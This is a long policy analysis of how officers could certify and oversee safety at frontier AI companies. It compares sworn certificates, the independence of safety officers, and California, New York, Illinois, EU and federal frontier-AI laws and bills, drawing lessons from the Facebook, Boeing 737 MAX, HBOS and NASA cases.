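Sub-certification is still worth having, mainly because someone may refuse to sign. An engineer who would never email the chief executive about mismatched versions might well refuse to sign a statement that the versions matched. But this works only if the form includes a specific question, such as "Which version did you test?", and if the certifying officer hears about refusals. Almost every engineer will answer yes to a question about whether they "complied with applicable testing procedures".

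### Does certification become paperwork?

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the Facebook settlement. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), he argued that the order let the company decide how much privacy its users should have, as long as it wrote down its reasons. He objected that the compliance officers were "charged only with ensuring that paperwork has been completed", and compared the arrangement to ordering carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. He called Zuckerberg's certificate "laudable, but limited" because it confirmed procedures and not any particular level of privacy. He thought Sarbanes-Oxley certificates were different because accounting standards give them a measurable benchmark.

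Simons and colleagues replied that the FTC could obtain only what it could win in court or negotiate, and that a court was unlikely to order more. They also argued that the certificates were only part of a system in which the board's privacy committee, the chief executive, the compliance officers, the outside assessor and the FTC would all receive information about compliance, so one might catch a problem that another missed. That is a reasonable defence of the settlement, but it does not really answer the point about benchmarks, because all five could confirm that a company completed its risk assessments without any of them asking whether the risks were acceptable.

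New York's certificates can become routine too. Big I New York tells insurance agencies to work through a checklist, certify compliance if every answer is yes, and acknowledge non-compliance otherwise. For a small agency, this is probably routine paperwork. But a checklist is a reasonable tool when its questions, such as whether staff use multi-factor authentication, have definite answers and a "no" leads to a different filing.

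*Are You Ready for It?*, a briefing by the law firm BakerHostetler, explains that firms could first file an acknowledgment instead of a certification for the 2023 calendar year. Before then, a firm that knew it had fallen short had no form on which to admit it. The same amendment strengthened the duty to keep evidence. Firms must keep the records behind either filing for five years, including those that identify systems in need of material improvement. The Facebook order goes further and requires the company to keep documents that "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance. Without a duty like that, a company could keep the favourable evidence and discard the rest.

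Giving officers a way to admit problems and requiring companies to keep records work best together. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an officer knows the intrusion test used the old version, and that punishment for a false certificate would cost the officer $20 million. If the company doesn't have to keep records, the chance that anyone proves the lie is 3%, so the expected cost of lying is $600,000. Requiring the company to keep the test logs raises the chance to 10% and the expected cost to $2 million.

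If an officer's only alternative to signing a false certificate is to refuse to sign, honesty may cost them a job worth $3 million. If the law provides a form for admitting the defect, honesty may cost them only a $1 million bonus. An officer who cares only about money will therefore lie unless the law provides both measures, in which case honesty costs $1 million and lying costs $2 million.

An officer who could have admitted noncompliance but signed the certificate instead can't easily claim that the law left them no honest option. But Part 500 does not guarantee leniency to firms that admit failures. It lists good faith, cooperation and whether the firm supplied false information among the factors that affect a penalty, and leaves the rest to the regulator. If regulators punished admissions as heavily as violations they discovered themselves, firms would soon stop admitting violations.

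The word "material" creates a further loophole. New York firms now certify only that they "materially complied", so an officer who would rather not file an acknowledgment can decide that a defect was too small to count. In the Thursday case, nobody knows whether using the old version makes a material difference until someone repeats the test. An AI rule could close most of this loophole by listing departures that always count as material, including testing the wrong version.

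None of this addresses Chopra's point about benchmarks. New York's regulator wrote the requirements that firms certify against, whereas AI developers in California write their own safety frameworks. Evidence duties and an admission route would make it riskier to lie about following a weak framework, but would not strengthen the framework.

The FTC later sought more than signatures. In a proposal to change the Facebook order, it alleged that the company had broken the order by misdescribing a feature that limited apps' access to users' data. The alleged misstatements began in 2018, before any certificate was due, so they are weak evidence about whether certification worked. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that the 2023 proposal would bar new products unless an assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses. Launching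 a product would therefore require the agreement of an outsider who has to examine the evidence, as well as the executives' signatures. Meta has been fighting the proposal in court, and MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) describes the government's effort in April 2026 to preserve it.

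## What makes a safety officer independent of commercial pressure?

In the Thursday case, a safety officer who reports the outdated intrusion test will probably delay a release that the chief executive has promised to customers. The officer's courage matters, but so do arrangements the company made long before: who can dismiss the officer, who sets their pay, and who else will hear the objection. The certifying officer depends on these arrangements too, because bad news reaches the certifying officer only if the people below can report it without risking their jobs or pay.

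### Eight features to check

Almost any company will call its safety officer independent. The checklist below pairs each feature of an independent role with the commercial pressure it counters and the evidence an outsider could ask for.

| Feature | Pressure it answers | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The board appoints and removes the officer | The chief executive replaces an officer who objects | Whether removal needs a board vote with recorded reasons |
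| Direct line to the board | Executives soften bad news or hold it back | How often the officer meets directors with no executive in the room |
| Pay not tied to launches or share price | A delay costs the officer money | The bonus terms, and how many of the company's shares the officer owns |
| Own budget and staff | Executives cut awkward work or move the people doing it | Who can change the budget mid-year, and who rates the staff |
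| Access to all information | Teams show the officer only finished, favourable reports | Whether the officer can open test logs without asking the team that made them |
| Stop authority | Executives hear the objection and release anyway | Who can overrule a stop, and whether they must give written reasons |
| No conflicting duties | The officer judges their own work | Every other post and target the officer has |
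| Channel to the regulator | The whole leadership, including the board, prefers silence | Whether the officer needs permission to make contact |

Under Swiss banking rules, according to the text KPMG reproduces, a bank's governing body must itself appoint and remove the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. This protects their independence only if the board is independent of the chief executive. A founder who controls the votes that elect the directors can still, in effect, dismiss the officer.

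Technology companies pay senior staff largely in shares, which makes it hard to separate a safety officer's pay from commercial pressure. Suppose an officer owns $20 million of stock and a week's delay would lower the share price by 1%. The delay would cost the officer $200,000. A disaster could wipe out the shares entirely, but if the chance of one is 0.1%, the officer's expected loss is only $20,000. The officer therefore has a financial reason to go ahead, even though a 0.1% chance of mass death may be far too high for everyone else. Paying the officer a fixed sum over several years would remove this incentive, but the company would need to offer enough cash to compete with its own share packages.

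A safety officer's authority to stop a release can vary in strength. The officer might have an outright veto, a veto that only the board can lift, or just the power to delay a release for 72 hours while directors read the objection. Even the weakest version is useful, because someone must then put their name to the decision to overrule the officer.

The features depend on one another. An officer with a veto but no access to the logs won't know when to use it. If the chief executive can fire the officer at will, even one who sees every log may decide to keep quiet.

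### How other fields build the role

The data protection officer is the closest existing match to the checklist. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, an organisation must give this officer resources and access to its data processing. It may not tell the officer how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and also acts as the regulator's contact point. But the officer has no authority to stop an activity, so a company can proceed despite their objections.

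Article 38 also forbids conflicting duties. The leading case on this rule is *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. The chipmaker X-FAB had a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. According to JD Supra, the company dismissed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the state data protection authority, and repeated the dismissal when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Two German courts sided with the officer. The CJEU ruled that member states may give these officers extra protection against dismissal, but that this protection can't require a company to keep an officer who has a conflict of interest.

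According to National Law Review's summary of the court's test for a conflict, the officer cannot determine the objectives and methods of data processing, and courts must look at each organisation's structure to decide. Germany's Federal Labour Court then upheld the dismissal. The same test would disqualify an AI safety officer who also sets training goals or release dates. It would also raise doubts about Anthropic's proposed officer, who would check their own work.

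Under EU medicines law, a Qualified Person must certify each batch of a drug before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must always have at least one such person available, and the law specifies their education and practical experience. The Qualified Person is often an ordinary employee. Their independence comes mostly from being the only person in the company who can lawfully release the batch, and from having a professional standing of their own to lose. A manufacturer that unexpectedly replaces its Qualified Person must tell the regulator immediately. That rule would be easy to copy for AI, and it would alert the regulator to a suspicious dismissal without stopping a company from removing someone incompetent. The veto would be harder to copy, because AI models lack the kind of agreed specification that a batch of medicine has.

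In shipping, a safety officer's independence relies on access to top management. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had earlier asked for a light to show whether the doors were closed, and managers ashore had dismissed the request. The international safety code that followed requires every shipping company to designate a person ashore who monitors the safety of each ship, has direct access to the highest level of management, and ensures that ships get adequate resources. The designated person can't halt a voyage, but the code gives the ship's master overriding authority on safety.

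NASA separated safety from the schedule after losing the space shuttle *Columbia* and its seven astronauts in February 2003. Foam had struck the wing at launch, and managers did not obtain the images of the damage that engineers asked for during the flight. The accident investigation board found that the shuttle programme controlled the money for its own safety work. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and decide on every waiver from them, with funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under NASA's system, a project manager needs agreement from a technical authority outside the project to depart from a requirement, and a dispute between them can go up to the head of the agency.

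NASA's approach to waivers is probably the most useful idea here for AI companies. In the Thursday case, someone proposes to treat a three-week-old intrusion test result as close enough. This would keep the test requirement but effectively waive it for this release, and under NASA's approach the executive who promised the release could not grant that waiver.

### Boeing staff who signed for the regulator

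The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises employees of manufacturers to do much of the work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who dealt with it directly. In 2009, Boeing joined a scheme under which it chose and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role at the time of the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

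The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A US House committee later traced how MCAS was certified. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed that the company could describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function.

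In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this and did not tell the FAA. It also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, but these rates are worrying because the representatives' job required them to be able to refuse their employer.

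The representatives formally had two of the strongest features on the checklist. They could refuse to approve a design, and they legally worked for the regulator. But Boeing managers decided their pay and promotion, and the House committee's evidence suggests that this mattered more.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new representative, and managers who interfere with representatives face penalties. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, alleging among other things that an employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX that the representative had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery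 schedule.

### HBOS and its head of regulatory risk

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank. His team found that the bank's sales culture had outgrown its controls. Moore later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board to slow down, and that the finance director had kept the warning from being properly minuted. In November 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. The bank gave the top risk job to a sales manager who, according to Moore, had never worked in risk management.

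Moore complained that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job. The bank's auditor investigated at the bank's request and rejected the complaint. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority, accepted that conclusion. Crosby was a member of the regulator's board at the time. Moore settled his legal claim on terms that required his silence, and he did not speak publicly until 2009, after HBOS had needed a government rescue. Crosby denied the allegations but resigned from the regulator.

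Moore could report to the board and did, but he had no protection from dismissal by the executive whose strategy he had criticised. The regulator was a weak second route for his concerns because it relied on an inquiry the bank had commissioned.

In its 2013 report on the bank's failure, a parliamentary commission concluded that the group risk function had low status, and that successive risk directors had little experience of risk management and knew their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. This suggests that the check for conflicting duties should also cover the job an officer expects to have next. An officer who expects to run the product division has a reason to please that division now, even if they have no other duties.

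The HBOS case is better evidence of how a company can remove an independent officer than of what such an officer would have prevented. Moore's criticisms were mostly about selling to retail customers, while the heaviest losses came from corporate lending, where the bank wrote off about £25 billion. HBOS might still have failed if it had kept him.

### Do stronger risk officers reduce risk?

Two governance failures can't show how much independence helps on average, and nobody has run a large study of safety officers. The closest evidence is about chief risk officers at US banks.

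Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies that held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives;
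- how their pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

They combined the six into one index and compared it with "tail risk", a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had tail risk about 5% lower the next year, or 13% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. This is a modest improvement, from an average loss of 4.7% on those days to roughly 4.4% or 4.1%. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

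The index measures status more than independence. None of the six facts it uses shows who could dismiss the officer or whether the officer could stop a trade. Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight separately. Neither was significantly linked to tail risk once they compared each bank with itself over time.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied how the risk officer's reporting line related to bank share returns between July 2007 and December 2008. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at otherwise similar banks, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Having the officer on the executive board made no significant difference.

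These are huge effects, and people who recommend a board reporting line often cite the study. But the reporting-line result rests on only 85 of the study's 372 banks. The officer reported to the board at just seven of those 85 and to the chief executive at six. If one of the seven banks with board reporting had returned 70 points less, the group's average would have fallen by 10 points. The calculation also adjusts for 14 other bank characteristics, which is a lot for so few cases. In addition, the study measures shareholder returns, which are a rough substitute for safety.

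The result for risk committees is more intuitive. Having a committee was associated with lower returns, but each additional meeting a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee had to meet about six or seven times a year before the bank did better than one with no committee. The average committee met about four times a year.

### Why careful companies may choose stronger officers

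It is hard to tell from either study whether strong risk officers made banks safer, because the banks chose their own officers and cautious banks may have chosen stronger ones. Suppose that half of 100 companies are cautious, with a 2% chance of a serious failure, and half are reckless, with a 10% chance. Forty of the cautious companies and ten of the reckless ones appoint a strong safety officer, and the officers have no effect on the risk. Companies with a strong officer will still have a failure rate of only 3.6%, against 8.4% for the rest. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that a strong officer cuts the risk by more than half.

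The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a bank that plans to take large risks may appoint a strong officer to manage them, which would make the officer look useless or harmful. Ellul and Yerramilli tested which pattern fitted better using banks' responses to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. So a bank's attitude to risk seems to persist, and to shape both the risks it takes and the officer it appoints.

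To get round this problem, one test predicted each bank's index from the average rise in the index at other banks of similar size. The link with lower tail risk remained, but banks of similar size also have similar businesses and supervisors, so the test doesn't fully settle the matter.

A law that forces companies to appoint an officer gives a cleaner test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US banks with at least $50 billion of assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add either with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' later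 summary, reports 120 versions of the analysis. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, which is about what chance alone would produce. It rose significantly in 14% and did not change significantly in the other 83%.

This is the best-designed of the three studies, and its results are discouraging for any law that merely tells AI companies to name a safety officer. It is much weaker evidence about a law that gives the officer real power, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded only whether the post existed. The act required the risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but public filings did not show whether this happened. There were also too few banks near $50 billion, the threshold for requiring a risk officer, to compare those just above it with those just below.

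Appointing an officer might even make matters worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy more new derivatives whose risks nobody had tested. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers had "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits by taking banks up to their permitted limits. Other managers may also have become less careful once someone else was in charge of risk. An AI safety officer could similarly shift from asking whether a model is safe to finding the quickest way to satisfy the safety framework.

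### Independence and influence

Thompson's conflict between independence and good information applies to safety officers too. An officer who stays out of product meetings will hear about the old model version late, if at all, and may have little influence over engineers. But after a year of attending every meeting and working towards the same launch, an officer may want it as much as everyone else does. The bank studies don't settle which is worse. Aebi and colleagues favour a reporting line to the board, while most of the features Ellul and Yerramilli measured are signs of rank inside the company.

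One answer is to split the work between an accountable executive and a safety officer. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a model from banking and other industries to AI. The first line is the managers who build and sell products and are responsible for the risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who help and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, a team inside the company that reports to the board and checks whether the other two lines work. The accountable executive would belong to the first line and the safety officer to the second.

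Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why a board needs to hear from both the risk officer and the head of audit. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The risk officer tells them how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells them how far to trust that report. In the Thursday case, the safety officer might report that the intrusion risk is within limits. An auditor would point out that nobody at the company routinely checks which version a team has tested. Schuett adds that staff who see misconduct could report it to internal audit, which is independent of management, without having to send sensitive information outside the company.

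The split lets the safety officer stay close enough to engineers to be useful to them, because someone else is wholly detached from them. It has limits, most of which Schuett acknowledges. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and checks can delay releases by weeks or months. Critics of the three-lines model also argue that sharing responsibility for risk among several people leaves nobody really in charge of it, which is Thompson's problem of many hands.

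There is also no good evidence that the three-lines model reduces risk, despite its popularity. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% reported that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it worked. Some studies find that internal audit on its own strengthens controls and helps to catch fraud. HBOS also had three lines of defence, and the parliamentary commission found the second line very weak.

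*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares options for what to audit and when. Auditing the models themselves gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, goes out of date quickly and can delay a release. Auditing how the company makes decisions costs less and causes less friction. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company with a yearly audit would release about three between audits. It would probably do better to audit its procedures yearly, including how it matches test reports to model versions, and make quick spot checks before individual releases.

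The most awkward choice is how much access to give auditors. Auditors who can read test logs and inspect model systems give much better assurance than those who only read policies, but each extra person with access increases the risk that secrets leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest making an employee head of audit, who would bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. An outside firm might look more independent, but it would probably see less and would also want the company to renew its contract.

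A company with two posts need not give one person every feature on the checklist. The safety officer most needs stop authority, full access to information and a seat in the meetings where people set release dates. The officer should also be able to reach the board without the chief executive's permission. The head of audit needs no stop authority and should have no part in releases, but the board alone should decide that person's pay and dismissal. Both need protection from the chief executive and should be free to call the regulator.

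## What do laws and bills on frontier AI ask of named officers?

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed punish companies, not the people who run them. A 2024 California bill at first required a senior officer of each developer to swear every year that the company had complied. The bill no longer required this oath when it reached the governor, who vetoed it. Some current proposals in Congress would put individuals at risk of punishment, in different ways.

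| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Person it singles out | Company officer's signature | Whom the state can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, June 2024 version | Later amended | Senior staff in charge of the safety protocol | Yearly, under penalty of perjury | The company, and the signer for perjury |
| California SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in September 2024 | Senior staff in charge of the safety protocol | Yearly, with no perjury clause | The company |
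| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody | None | The company |
| New York RAISE Act, rewritten text | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Three contacts for the regulator | None | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | An outside auditor | None under oath | The company |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026; the code is voluntary | Under the code, a senior executive who monitors risk | None | The company |
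| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Pending, and since revised | Three contacts for the regulator | None | The company, and people who defy an emergency order |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Outline only | An independent chief safety officer | Quarterly, under penalty of perjury | The company, and the signer for perjury |

### How California weakened its sworn certificate

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. The June version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department and required developers to send it three kinds of sworn document. A developer that wanted an exemption for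 a harmless model had to swear to its reasons before training began. After testing a trained model, a developer had to certify its methods and results. Each year, it also had to certify that it had complied with the bill's safety rules. The bill specified who had to sign only for this yearly certificate, which required the signature of the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer".

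That officer would have sworn each year that the company had followed the rules, including a ban on releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a weapon, $500 million of damage from certain attacks, or something comparably grave. The certificate was therefore partly an outcome certificate, the kind that an honest officer has the most trouble signing. It also had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would prove insufficient, so the officer would have sworn that the remaining risk was reasonable while explaining how the safeguards might fail.

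The June amendments had already made the oath easier to take. A developer claiming an exemption no longer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model was hazardous, but only to provide "reasonable assurance" that it was not, which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. A developer that claimed an exemption by honest mistake could also stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of the end of training and shutting the model down until it met the full requirements.

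Perjury is a felony in California, with a prison term of up to four years. The signer must lie wilfully, but the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement that the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to one the signer knows to be false. If the officer in the Thursday case had sworn flatly that the company had tested the released model, with no idea whether it had, the officer would probably have been in more danger under California law than under the federal perjury law. An officer who honestly believed the team leader's report would probably have been safe.

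Opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how other people would misuse their models. Wiener replied that the perjury clause punished only deliberate lies to the state. He was largely right about the law, but a start-up founder would understandably be nervous about swearing, under penalty of perjury, that no unreasonable risk remained.

In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury clause, which left the bill with no criminal penalties. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care. The bill that the California Legislature passed still required the same officers to sign a document each year, but it was now a "statement of compliance" to the attorney general.

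Unlike the June version, the final version also required the signing officer to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed and the testing behind the statement, and to give contact details for any outside parties they had relied on. An officer who had seen only a one-page summary of the intrusion test would have had to say so in writing. The attorney general could then have asked any outside testers which version of the model they had received. This requirement would probably have done more to make signers careful than a perjury clause that prosecutors could seldom use. It also improves on the Facebook order, which lets the chief executive rely on sub-certifications without telling the regulator what they read.

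But a false statement would have had few consequences. The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. It applied only when a violation killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the attorney general's main option would have been to seek a court order against the company, and the bill set no penalty for the signer.

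Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, so we can infer little from the veto about officer signatures. Still, the law he signed a year later did not include the bill's signature requirement.

### The laws that states and the EU have adopted

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance practices, but the developer can do this without naming anyone. The company pays the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

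SB 53 affects officers mainly by giving them information. A large developer must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. It must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report doesn't go to anyone accused in it. SB 1047 had a similar rule. Executives who receive a report will find it much harder to claim later that they didn't know about the danger, though they wouldn't go to prison for ignoring it. If an engineer reported that teams often test outdated versions, every senior executive should hear about it within about three months. That is too slow to stop a release due that week, but the report could matter a great deal in a lawsuit about the next release.

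New York initially went further, with a duty to designate senior personnel in the 2025 print of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders that they would rewrite it. The rewritten text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops that duty. A large developer must describe its "internal governance practices", as in California, and file a disclosure statement that gives the state primary, secondary and tertiary contacts. The point of contact is responsible for "receiving inquiries", a description that someone with no authority over safety would meet. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but without the contacts' details.

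The rewrite is stricter than the 2025 print in one respect, because it replaces the ban on knowing falsehoods with California's rule, which also covers careless ones. It also removes the person who might have prevented careless statements. The penalties are now up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. A developer that files false information in its disclosure statement can also owe $1,000 for each day that it fails to correct it, or $365,000 a year. This is about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company that the rule covers.

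New York could still come to require officers' signatures, because the new AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already collects signed cybersecurity certificates under Part 500. The office will decide the form and contents of the disclosure statement and can add reporting requirements by rule. It could plausibly require a senior executive to sign the statement. It would find it harder to require an executive to certify compliance with the whole safety framework, because a developer could argue in court that the legislature had considered a clause about responsible officers and removed it.

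Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a briefing on that summer's policy changes. An audit may embarrass an executive who neglected safety work, but the company pays any resulting fine.

The largest possible fines are in Europe. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine again applies only to the company. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

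The act also requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking its obligations, they must end the appointment and immediately tell the EU's AI Office why. No US frontier law places a similar duty on anyone. But the representative can be a firm rather than a person, and is likely to know far less about a model than the developer's own safety officer.

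More detailed rules about people are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter deals with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and includes a commitment to allocate responsibility for that risk inside the company:

- A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages the risk.
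- The managers whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, own it.
- At least one senior executive supports and monitors the risk management, and may not also be in charge of research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that it all works, and reports to the board.

The last three closely resemble the three lines that Schuett recommended. The monitoring executive is the closest role to a designated safety officer in any frontier AI rules now in use. The code keeps that executive out of product development, which is roughly the conflict-of-interest test that the CJEU set for data protection officers. It also commits companies to give these people adequate resources. It does not require any of them to certify the results, and the act does not let any regulator fine or ban them personally if the arrangement fails.

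### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the federal bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the U.S. House of Representatives sent it to committee on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

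The bill as introduced requires several signatures, all from people outside the company. Every large developer must hire an auditor once a year to check whether it follows its safety framework, and the lead auditor signs the report. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough, which the compliance audit does not cover. The organisation's lead partner must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the organisation is qualified and free of conflicts of interest.

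The developer then has 30 days to send the government its own report on the findings. The report must give the outside partner's name, email address and telephone number, but it does not have to name any of the developer's executives.

The outside signers also face little risk. The bill makes a licensed verification organisation immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless the suit is over death or serious injury and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An organisation that does poor work can lose its licence. The immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since no insurer would willingly cover a firm against a $1 trillion accident. But the bill then relies on signatures from people with limited liability and limited knowledge, and the executives who know most do not have to sign.

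The bill mentions company officers only in describing what the auditor must examine. The audit report must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. The same phrase appears in the final text of SB 1047 and in the 2025 print from the New York State Senate. Assessing empowerment is more useful than assessing designation. An auditor could report that a company had appointed a safety officer with no budget, no access to test logs and no power to stop a release, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report. However, the bill sets no minimum for the power these officers must have.

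For ordinary violations, a company can owe up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that ignored one requirement for a year could therefore owe $365 million, far more than the state laws allow, but the liability would still fall on the company rather than on individual officers.

The bill would penalise individuals only for violating the commerce secretary's emergency orders, which could cover a model's training, release and internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could come before any formal finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh evidence. Orders would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knew about the order and worked with them to violate it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a person who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures"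 a violation, would face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both.

Suppose the secretary orders the company to hold back its new model, and the chief executive tells the team to release it anyway. The chief executive has directed a violation, and an engineer who has read the order and releases the model may have committed one too. A safety officer who argued against the release has done nothing wrong.

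If no order arrives and the company releases the model on the strength of the outdated intrusion test, nobody faces prison under the bill, however careless the release was. The crime is disobeying an order, which is much easier to prove than most of the offences in earlier sections. The order identifies the model and what must stop, so a prosecutor has to show only that the executive knew about the order and went ahead anyway. But the threat of prison works only if the government notices the danger in time to issue an order. To help with this, the bill requires a verification organisation to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. In the Thursday case, the alert would probably still come too late unless the organisation found the problem by Monday.

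The July text would also have limited what states could ask of officers. It barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. A state rule requiring officers to file compliance certificates would probably have been barred too, since officers would be reporting to the state on how their company manages catastrophic risk. The bill's own ban on false statements covered only knowing ones, so a company that made false statements carelessly would have faced a weaker rule than under the state laws the bill would have replaced.

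Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for using AI to build new models. If that version passed, California could bring back SB 1047's signature requirement, with or without the oath.

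### Outside testers instead of company signatures

The two other serious federal bills would reduce the need to trust a company's word. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, would require approval before each release. It would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, as the FRONTIER Act would. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

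If an outside evaluator runs the intrusion test, a company's certificate that the test was run adds less. But the evaluator still depends on the company for some facts, above all whether the model being tested is the one that customers will get. A short signed statement confirming this would fit well into either bill. An honest officer could easily check it, and an investigator could easily disprove it if it were false.

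The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This liability falls on the company, so it has the limits that Shavell described. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

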